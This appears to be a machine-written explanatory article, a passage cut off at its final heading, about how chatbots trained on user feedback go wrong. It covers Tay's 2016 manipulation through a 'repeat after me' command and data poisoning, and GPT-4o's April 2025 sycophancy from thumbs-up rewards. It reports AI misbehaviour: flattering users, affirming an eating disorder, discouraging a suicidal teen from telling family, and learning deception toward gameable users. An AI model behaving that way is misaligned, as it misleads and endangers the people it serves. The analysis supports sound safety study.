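# Adversarial minorities and sincere majorities as sources of corrupted chatbot feedback

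## What are the two ways that learning from users goes wrong?

After releasing a chatbot, developers can collect what people type and how they rate the answers, and use this to adjust the next version. This can go wrong in two ways. A small hostile group can deliberately feed the chatbot bad examples, which is the usual account of what happened to Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft took offline in 2016 within a day of launching it. Ordinary users can also do damage without meaning to, by rewarding the answers that please them, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and then withdrew in April 2025.

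### How a chatbot learns from users

User feedback is anything users do that a developer turns into training data, such as clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) also include whether someone continues the conversation, the mood of their next message, and whether they come back the following day. Users' replies can contain feedback too. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for it in two public collections of chat logs and separated praise from four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out that the answer was wrong, pointing out the error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something the answer left out.

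Most of the time, though, users give no explicit feedback. In a sample of 10,000 exchanges that *WildReward* (2026) drew from one of those collections, about 82% of follow-up messages contained none, 17% were negative and 1% positive. Reaction buttons don't provide more. About 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot received a heart, the reaction that Han and colleagues chose to study, and the hearts clustered in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, often at the end of a conversation. A developer who trains on hearts is therefore using a small and rather unrepresentative sample of users' opinions.

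Developers still have reasons to train chatbots on user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that it is free, whereas paid raters are expensive, and that satisfied users are good for business. It could also make a chatbot suit each person better.

The simplest way to learn from users' messages is to copy them. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that did this. During a conversation, the program estimated how satisfied its partner was. If the estimate was above a threshold, it stored the partner's reply as an example to imitate. If not, it apologised, asked what it should have said instead, and stored the answer as another example. Retraining on these examples improved the chatbot's conversation, although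 nobody had inspected or cleaned the answers. But the partners were crowdworkers told to chat naturally, and a chatbot that imitates its users will also imitate the unpleasant ones unless something keeps their messages out.

Chatbots can also store memories, which are notes about a user, such as a job or a preference, that the model reads in later conversations with that user. Memories do not change the model itself, so they do not ordinarily reach other users. They may still make flattery worse for the user concerned. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this happened in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

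Training on ratings has a wider reach, because it changes the model for everyone.

### One round of preference training

Preference training adjusts a model to give more of the answers people rated highly. Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The chatbot answers that it is not, and the user, who has always heard otherwise, presses thumbs-down. The developer stores the question, answer and rating with many others, and uses them to train a reward model, a second neural network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer to a given question. The chatbot then writes new answers to a large set of questions, and the reward model scores each one. Training changes the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The developer tests the result, releases it, and starts collecting ratings again.

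The reward signal is the score that training pushes the model to increase. Developers usually combine several such signals. OpenAI says it considers correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among other things, and the weights it gives them shape the model's final behaviour.

Ratings in this kind of training originally came from hired contractors rather than the public. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a screening test to hire 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the chatbot's responses. The researchers acknowledged that this fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly those contractors and themselves. A thumbs-up button on a public chatbot instead collects ratings from people who have been neither hired nor given instructions.

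The arithmetic underneath is short. When raters choose between two answers, developers commonly assume that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that best match the choices people made. Training then seeks the highest value of

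average reward − (1/β) × distance from the starting model,

where the distance term stops the model from wandering off into high-scoring nonsense. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat β as the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the harder training pushes toward high-reward answers and away from the model's earlier behaviour.

Three abbreviations come up constantly in this field.

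- RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the procedure just described: fit a reward model to people's preferences, then train the chatbot to score well on it.
- DPO, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot straight from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model; it comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*.
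- KTO, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced, needs only a yes-or-no mark on each single answer.

KTO therefore suits a thumbs button especially well, since users rarely see two answers to the same question side by side. The choice of method probably matters less here than it might seem. Williams and colleagues used a repeated form of KTO and expected other methods to have the same problem, because it comes from the feedback.

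A round of training on user reactions can produce more of the reaction it measures and still make the chatbot worse, as happened in Meta's experiment with hearts. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart, and added its score to existing scores for helpfulness and safety. They then ran an A/B test, a trial in which some users get a new version and the rest the old one. With a light weight on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7%. With three times that weight, it rose by 28%, from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. The tone became more cheerful. But the heavier version scored 16% worse on helpfulness and had picked up a habit of saying goodbye, sometimes repeatedly, because messages with "bye" in them had tended to attract hearts.

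Rounds can also be quick. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company turns user interactions into reward signals for its coding assistant and produces a new version of it every five hours.

### What sycophancy means

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, through agreement, praise or validation, at the expense of truth or good advice. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower definition that counts only agreement with a false belief the user has stated or implied. They measure how often a model endorses such beliefs across a set of questions that contain them, and exclude mistakes the model would make without any hint from the user. A chatbot that tells the Great Wall believer "yes, you can see it" is sycophantic by this definition only if the user's belief caused the answer.

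*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes whether a model adopts the user's position from how warmly it evaluates that position or the person who holds it, and cites evidence that the two have separable mechanisms inside language models. A chatbot could stop agreeing with falsehoods and still overpraise users' work.

### The same button in different hands

Imagine one chatbot with one thumbs button, and 10,000 people who rate its answers in a given week.

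Suppose a hundred of a chatbot's 10,000 users meet on a message board and decide to teach it to insult people. They ask it for insults, press thumbs-up when it produces one, and press thumbs-down when it stays polite. The other 9,900 users easily outvote them on polite answers, but hardly anyone else sees an insulting answer, so nearly all the ratings on insults come from the hundred. A reward model trained on everyone's ratings will therefore score insults highly. The hundred are an adversarial minority, a small group of users who deliberately give misleading input or ratings to change what the chatbot learns. Their method is data poisoning, the deliberate placing of misleading examples in training data.

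With the hundred removed, everyone left rates honestly. Some of these users believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and say so in their questions. When the chatbot agrees, 60 out of every 100 press thumbs-up, and when it politely corrects them, 50 do. If the reward is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, agreeing earns 0.60 and correcting earns 0.50, so training favours agreeing. This difference of 0.10 is the reward tilt. These users are a sincere majority, meaning ordinary people who rate honestly but on average favour answers that please them. A slight average tilt is enough to mislead training, even if most of them don't care about flattery.

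### Intent and number

The hundred conspirators differ from the Great Wall believers in both motive and number, and comparing the two groups tends to make these differences look like one. Either kind of feedback, malicious or honest, can come from few users or many.

| | From few users | From many users |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Adversarial minority: a hundred people reward insults | Hostile crowd: half of all raters give false marks |
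| Honest | A few gameable users: a handful of people reward encouragement of a harmful habit | Sincere majority: raters slightly prefer agreement on average |

A public chatbot cannot count on hostility being rare. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, call honest users helpers and the rest trolls, and test their methods on data with equal numbers of each. They also had crowdworkers judge a sample of messages that members of the public wrote to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. The crowdworkers rated 31% of the messages as poor quality and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate, which is roughly 13% of the sample. These figures count messages, so they don't show how many users were rude or whether any of them were acting together.

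Feedback from a few sincere users can also do harm. A user is gameable if a model can get positive feedback from them by giving harmful or deceptive answers. Williams and colleagues found in simulations that a model could learn to behave harmfully toward gameable users even when they were only 2% of users.

A developer can count the users who give a rating, but their intent is harder to determine because the button records only the press. Williams and colleagues list four reasons why feedback may reward the wrong thing. One is malice, and the other three are honest errors: people like to have their views confirmed, they rate an answer before its bad consequences arrive, and they often cannot see what the chatbot did, for instance when it claims to have booked a flight and has not. Each of these errors produces the same thumbs-up that a saboteur would give.

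Some feedback is difficult to classify as hostile or sincere. Ju and colleagues include among their trolls a lazy type, who adds random errors out of carelessness and without malice. Liu and colleagues noticed that users tend to praise a chatbot for going along with improper requests, and *WildReward* records a user complaining about a correct refusal. Han and colleagues found a similar problem at scale. Their reward model sometimes marked down proper refusals, since people seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just turned them down. A user who is annoyed at being refused a forbidden answer is truthfully reporting how they felt, but training on that rating would still teach the chatbot something its developer does not want.

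### The claim about speed, visibility and repair

People who distinguish hostile feedback from honest feedback usually also claim that hostile feedback does abrupt, visible and fixable damage, while honest approval of flattery does slow, systematic damage that is hard to detect.

When a few hostile users teach a chatbot to insult people, screenshots and complaints appear within hours, and the developer can find the accounts responsible, discard their ratings and retrain. A drift toward flattery is harder to notice because the chatbot's ratings improve as its advice gets worse. It is also harder to fix, because the bias comes from many users who each contributed a little and used the rating button as intended, which leaves no culprits to remove.

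None of this follows from the definitions, though. A patient hostile group could promote something less conspicuous than insults and spread its ratings over months. Honest approval could corrupt a chatbot in a single round of training if the developer gave the ratings enough weight. And a developer who knew what to look for might find flattery quite easy to measure but still hard to remove.

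## What went wrong with Tay, and was it ever fixed?

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Hostile users certainly got Tay to post abuse, but many of the worst posts came from a command that made it repeat whatever they typed. It is much less clear that their abuse changed what Tay wrote by itself, so the public evidence supports only part of the usual account that users taught it to post such messages.

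### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft designed Tay to sound like a 19-year-old American girl and entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Its stated purpose was research on "conversational understanding". According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and planned for it to learn more language patterns from the people it talked to. Anyone could write to it on Twitter or the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe.

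Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, gave the most detailed timeline of launch day, a Wednesday, on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a section of the anonymous message board 4chan whose users like to provoke respectable people. For nearly six hours they goaded Tay more or less at random. At about 16:50 someone discovered by chance that Tay would copy your next message if you typed "repeat after me". Five minutes later, instructions appeared on the board, with an example showing that the trick worked.

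By the end of the day Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known female game developer, as Ingram (2016) reported in *Fortune*. It signed off shortly after midnight with a message about humans needing sleep. By then it had posted more than 95,000 times, about a hundred times a minute. Microsoft deleted many of the offensive posts and blocked users who had prompted them, according to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*.

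Microsoft's explanation shifted over the next two days. On Thursday the company described Tay as a machine learning project and said "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which sounds like an admission that users had taught it. In another statement, which DW quoted, Microsoft instead blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He attributed the posts to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, and admitted to a "critical oversight". He did not identify the vulnerability, mention the repeat command or say how many people took part.

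On Thomas's timeline, "coordinated" describes what happened after 16:55 better than what happened before it, because the morning's trolls shared a target but had no method.

### Taught, or made to repeat?

Tay's offensive posts could have had different causes. A user might have dictated the words, or Tay might have composed them from language it had absorbed before launch or from language users fed it during the day. Users poisoned Tay's data only if their messages changed what it later composed, and copying a sentence on command does not change the program.

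Davi Ottenheimer made the strongest case for dictation, in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). He went through tens of thousands of Tay's posts and concluded that almost all the objectionable ones were dictated. He explained that the trolls would screenshot Tay's last post without the command above it, so that a copied sentence looked like the chatbot's own opinion.

Ottenheimer's count is hard to check, because he published only a small sample that he himself called non-random. He also claimed support from *The Verge*, whose reporter had searched Tay's posts and found that many of the nastiest were copies. But the reporter also wrote that some of Tay's weirder remarks came unprompted, and Ottenheimer left that sentence out when he quoted the article, which the AI Incident Database has archived.

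When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas found the conversation in Google's cache and confirmed that no repeat command came before it. A reporter for MIT Technology Review did little more than doubt whether Tay could summarise an encyclopedia entry, and Tay replied with a remark about Taylor Swift and rape. Tay also told someone who asked about the Holocaust that "it was made up".

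Tay could therefore be offensive without being told what to say, but writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same posts about whether trolls had taught it to be. IEEE Spectrum gives the Gervais reply as an example of Tay having internalised the trolls' language. On Exploring Possibility Space, Thomas treats it as an ordinary mistake by a program that assembles sentences from a large body of text: it connected Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, then attached them to the wrong man. He suggests that the same sentence pattern could have produced a harmless answer about Jesus if the question had been whether Gervais was a Christian. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* similarly attributes the Holocaust reply to word associations that Tay drew from its training material and from what it met afterwards. It is impossible to tell from a single reply which of those two sources was responsible,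 since public data gathered before launch probably already contained plenty of jokes about Hitler.

Thomas originally wrote that Tay learned from dictated phrases, which entered its language system and became available for later conversations. He then looked for cases where Tay had reused a dictated phrase, found none, and withdrew the claim in an update. This is evidence against lasting learning, but not strong evidence, because the posts he was searching were disappearing. AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) reports that the offensive posts had all gone from Twitter and that many survived as screenshots, which tend to leave out the prompt that dictated a post.

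The claim that users taught Tay has nevertheless entered reference works. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, records that attackers skewed Tay's dataset by repeatedly using racist language. An attack on a chatbot that learns from its users would work this way, but showing that it happened to Tay would require comparing what Tay composed before and after the abuse, ideally with a log of any changes to the model in between.

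Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot, much smaller than Tay, began making racist remarks a day or two after launch. The developer read the logs, traced its hostility toward Asians to one particularly vitriolic user, and left it running to see whether it would recover. Months later it was less racist but still had occasional lapses. One hostile person can therefore do lasting damage to a chatbot that keeps learning from users after launch. Microsoft was in a position to run the same check on Tay, but Lee's apology includes no logs and reports no such check.

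Tay's model may not have changed at all during those 16 hours. Lee wrote that Microsoft expected it to get "better and better" through interaction, but he did not say how often it would update. Before the shutdown, a company spokeswoman said whatever Tay learned would "inform future products", which could just mean that engineers would study the conversations later.

The origin of the repeat command is uncertain too. Thomas suspected that it was a hand-written rule left over from early development, because following an order is an odd skill for a system built to chat. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he traced it to ALICE, an older chatbot with freely available scripts. A 2001 version of those scripts had rules for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this". But when he tried ALICE online, only "repeat this" made it copy his words, while "repeat after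 me" produced three dots. This evidence is weaker than the post's title suggests, and Thomas acknowledged in his earlier post that he had no access to Tay's code and might be wrong.

If the command was a leftover rule, Tay is a poor example of an adversarial minority corrupting what a chatbot learns. The trolls were hostile and probably a small share of the people who wrote to Tay, but they could get what they wanted without teaching it anything. They dictated many of the worst posts, and the rest can be explained without Tay having learned from them. Tay may still have learned from the trolls in ways that left no public trace.

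### Should Microsoft have seen it coming?

Lee wrote that his team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. Some of the filtering was visible in Tay's nearly identical disapproving replies about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry, and its stock answers about Eric Garner, whom New York police had killed in 2014. Microsoft had evidently drawn up a list of dangerous topics, but the Holocaust was either missing from it or badly covered. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar said at the time that Tay should have refused to respond to words like "Holocaust" from the start.

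Microsoft also had the reassuring precedent of XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it had released in China in 2014, but XiaoIce's popularity was not good evidence that Tay could withstand an attack. XiaoIce had some 40 million users by the time of Lee's apology and had suffered no comparable collapse. *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, from Santa Clara University, cites a newspaper report of young Chinese people messaging XiaoIce from their phones, often after a break-up or the loss of a job. Somebody who coaxes a vile remark out of a chatbot in private has no audience for it, whereas on Twitter having an audience was most of the appeal. China also censors online speech far more heavily than the United States does. Lee described Tay as an attempt to find out whether such a chatbot would work in a "radically different cultural environment".

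In their ethics paper *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argued that the outcome was foreseeable even if the particular trick was not. They wrote that software that changes itself in response to its users always has this sort of weakness, because developers cannot know how it will behave once the public uses it, and that developers should therefore assume it will misbehave and limit the damage in advance. They called taking Tay down "reactive, not proactive", and could not tell whether Microsoft had acted because of the posts or because of the outcry.

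They wanted Microsoft to begin with volunteers in a controlled setting, and to have staff monitor Tay closely for at least its first 24 hours online. With proper monitoring, they argued, the public would have seen none of the abuse, and the attackers could not have known whether they had succeeded. If Tay posted a hundred times a minute and each post took five seconds to read, eight or nine people working without a break could have checked everything before it went out. Replies would have been slower, and the work would have been unpleasant.

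The weak point in their argument is the assumption that Tay learned its attackers' rhetoric. If the trolls dictated most of the abuse, the problem was an ordinary feature that could embarrass any public chatbot, whether or not it learned. If anything, this makes Microsoft's position worse, because an unpredictable learning system is difficult to test, while a tester could find within an afternoon a fixed command that copies any sentence. Thomas blamed poor quality control for this reason. Checking posts before publication would have caught both dictated and composed abuse, so the recommendation holds even if the diagnosis was wrong.

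### Withdrawn rather than repaired

In his apology, Lee said Microsoft was "hard at work addressing the specific vulnerability" and that Tay would return only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

Microsoft accidentally re-released Tay five days later, on 30 March 2016, while still working on the chatbot, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, telling people "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and made the account private. The episode shows that Tay was unfit for release, but it provides little evidence about whether the repair worked, because the known failures had no clear connection with the previous week's attack.

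Microsoft never relaunched Tay. It never publicly described the vulnerability or any repair, so outsiders cannot tell whether engineers removed the repeat command, changed how the chatbot learned, or stopped working on it.

In December 2016 Microsoft released a successor called Zo, first on Kik. The documented difference from Tay is that Zo avoided contentious subjects. According to IEEE Spectrum, it shut down conversations about topics such as politics and religion, and if someone kept pressing, it left with a line such as "im better than u bye". Such a rule limits what a chatbot will discuss, but it does not make learning from strangers any safer. It is also unclear how much Zo learned from its users.

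The rule did not always keep Zo off forbidden subjects, even when users avoided them. In a conversation about healthcare, Zo told a reporter that the Quran was violent. Nobody had told it to say this, and the reporter had not raised religion. Blocking topics can stop people from steering a chatbot toward a forbidden subject, but it is less help when the chatbot raises the subject itself. Zo stayed on social networks until 2019.

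Tay offers only limited support for the claim that damage from hostile users is fixable. Microsoft stopped the abuse within a day by switching the chatbot off. Deleting a command that copies users' messages should be easy, and the company may well have done it. But Microsoft never demonstrated a chatbot that could learn in public from anyone and remain decent. Developers who train on user feedback today generally don't attempt this. Instead, they collect the feedback and screen it for hostile users before the model learns from it.

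## What happened when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' ratings?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later because it flattered users excessively. Part of its training had rewarded answers that users were likely to give a thumbs-up. Unlike Microsoft after Tay, OpenAI did not blame an attack. It believes honest ratings contributed to the flattery, but it has not published enough for outsiders to tell how much. The earlier version it restored was also sycophantic and stayed in use for months.

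### Four days in April

By April, OpenAI had been updating ChatGPT's GPT-4o for almost a year, often combining many small training changes that engineers had first tested separately. That month's update started reaching users on Thursday the 24th and had reached everyone by Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives more examples. One user claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley by sacrificing three cows and two cats, and ChatGPT reassured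 them that this wasn't wrong. Another pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and got them. These users were baiting the chatbot, so their screenshots show how far it would go when prodded, but not how often it flattered people who were sincere.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear something was wrong. Altman wrote that day that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

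Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model reads before a conversation, which was quick because it didn't require changing the model itself. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two versions. The old prompt told ChatGPT to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, at first blamed the old prompt for the problem. OpenAI later said that the line about vibes had not been the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt long before the problem began.

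On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. The company wrote in the first that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records only a user's immediate reaction, so it misses cases where someone enjoys lavish praise on Monday but finds it tiresome by Friday.

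In its May post, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model toward sycophancy. The company believed the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift.

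Adding a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one is unchanged, because training responds to the weighted total. In an invented example, the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and training favours honesty. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and training favours flattery. A fairly small change in weights could reverse the direction of training, which is one way a single update could do so much damage.

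Nathan Lambert (2025), who writes a newsletter about how companies train language models, offered a more specific guess in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He thought OpenAI had probably built a separate reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that high scores from this model were too easy to get. He wrote that training with several rewards always optimizes the simplest one. That would explain why a signal OpenAI meant as an addition came to dominate, but Lambert was inferring this from OpenAI's description and had no inside knowledge of the update.

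The evidence that memory contributed is weaker, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy only in some cases. Lambert points out that a broader effect would be hard to test for, because OpenAI would have to invent test users who covered the whole range of ordinary use.

When the May post appeared, Willison was surprised that OpenAI had collected thumbs ratings for a couple of years but apparently never used them this way. The signal may have been new, but OpenAI was already training on users' approval. In its April post, it said it uses thumbs ratings to teach its models how to apply its principles. Mint's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model* reports, based on Wall Street Journal interviews with people involved, that researchers had also shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained GPT-4o updates on their choices. The extra thumbs signal may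 explain why flattery jumped in late April, but it can't explain the flattery in the previous update, which Altman had also complained about.

### How the update passed its checks

Before a release, OpenAI ran "offline evaluations", which are sets of test questions in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results for this update generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, including people's emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

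The omission is hard to excuse, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI also wouldn't have had to invent the idea of a test, because its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries note.

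The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, like the people who attacked Tay. A user who sincerely asks for an opinion on a bad business plan is not malicious, and a chatbot that praises the plan does not help anyone commit a crime. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It tested for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to block a release.

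The update did best in A/B tests. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers created many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI measured its A/B tests partly by thumbs ratings, which the new reward signal had already trained the update to obtain. The tests were therefore a poor check on the training, since a model trained to please users would probably do well on them. OpenAI also used the tests to choose among candidate models, which gave users' approval a second way to shape the model. Even if engineers had left thumbs ratings out of the training, choosing the version users liked best could still have selected one that flattered them.

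The only warning came from experienced employees, who talk to each new model before launch to catch problems that don't show up in the numbers. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check". Some of these employees said that the update "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says that they were more worried about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing.

Employees gave the Times a somewhat different account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the problem and not just sensed it. Both accounts may be true, since OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o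 for a while. They might differ only on whether anyone recorded it as a formal finding on this update.

OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, but soon called the decision "the wrong call". Lambert attributes the decision to the habits of AI researchers, whose main skill is improving measured scores. When so many scores look good, it takes some courage to delay a release because a few colleagues find the model odd. OpenAI has since promised to let such doubts block a launch.

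### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI disclosed much more about its decision to release the update than about the training that went wrong. It did not publish the weight of the thumbs signal, whereas Meta's researchers had reported results at two different weights in their experiment with hearts. OpenAI also published no measurement of how much more sycophantic the update was than the previous version, so the size of the effect is known only from anecdotes.

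OpenAI also described no experiment that isolated the cause. Engineers could retrain the update without the thumbs signal, leave everything else the same, and compare the two models on a test of sycophancy. Because OpenAI suspects a combination of changes, they would then need to remove each of the others in turn. Each change had "looked beneficial individually", but the tests at the time did not measure sycophancy, so one change might have caused most of it by itself.

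Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams examined what had gone into HH and found that the problem came from giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is a firmer conclusion than the one OpenAI gave in May, and it suggests that the company may know more than it has said publicly. But the reporters don't explain how the teams reached that conclusion.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. He thought OpenAI had given good information about the launch decision but much less about how the sycophancy arose. He also noticed that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward and use them only to assess models.

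Some well-respected people in AI believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and backed down only because users objected. Lambert, who reported this view, rejected it. He said he had talked to people who train chatbots' behaviour at several companies, and that keeping users hooked was not remotely on their minds. The Times investigation complicates his defence, because it found that how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team by April 2025. OpenAI could have ended up with a flattering chatbot without wanting one, just by preferring the version that people came back to.

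Investigators may eventually get a clearer answer. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI on 12 June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects.

### The version that OpenAI went back to

The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but not all of it. OpenAI went back to an update from late March, known internally as GG, which was one of those Altman had called too sycophantic. GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose these gains by going back further. DeepLearning.AI's article says the replacement was a version from November 2024, but the Times and the Wall Street Journal both reported that it was the March update.

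Most of the evidence of serious harm concerns GPT-4o's behaviour over many months, and little of it can be attributed to the few days HH was live. In March, before that update, Altman and other executives were already getting puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to it about suicide that month and killed himself in April. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it had also discouraged him from telling his family. By November 2025 the Times had found nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots and says most involve GPT-4o.

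These collections show that some people were harmed, but not how much of the harm the flattery caused. So many people used GPT-4o that it would probably appear in most cases even if it were no worse than other chatbots, and some of those people would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But it made this estimate after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, and the estimate doesn't separate people the chatbot had made worse from those who were already unwell.

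In October 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. This suggests that OpenAI could have made GPT-4o safer for vulnerable people, but it doesn't show which part of GPT-4o's training had made it unsafe.

Some users say GPT-4o helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt and encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents. Users like him are sincere, and they may have good reason to approve of the model.

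### Retirement

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025. So many users objected that the company quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers. One user, Austin Gordon, had stopped using ChatGPT for several days because he missed GPT-4o's warmth. He later killed himself, and his family's lawsuit alleges that GPT-4o had written him a "suicide lullaby", as Harrison Dupré reported in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*.

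OpenAI still faced commercial pressure to please users. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. That month, Altman said that GPT-4o was "a model that some users really love" and was harming others.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer versions now offered the warmth that people had missed. Requests from GPT-4o's admirers had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to people cited by Mint, OpenAI said in internal meetings that it was also removing the model because it had found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain. More than 20,000 people signed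 petitions against the decision. That February a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns, and in at least one case killed someone else.

Business customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers kept access for longer through the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their products. OpenAI is scheduled to remove GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

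## How do batching and filtering keep hostile users out of the training data?

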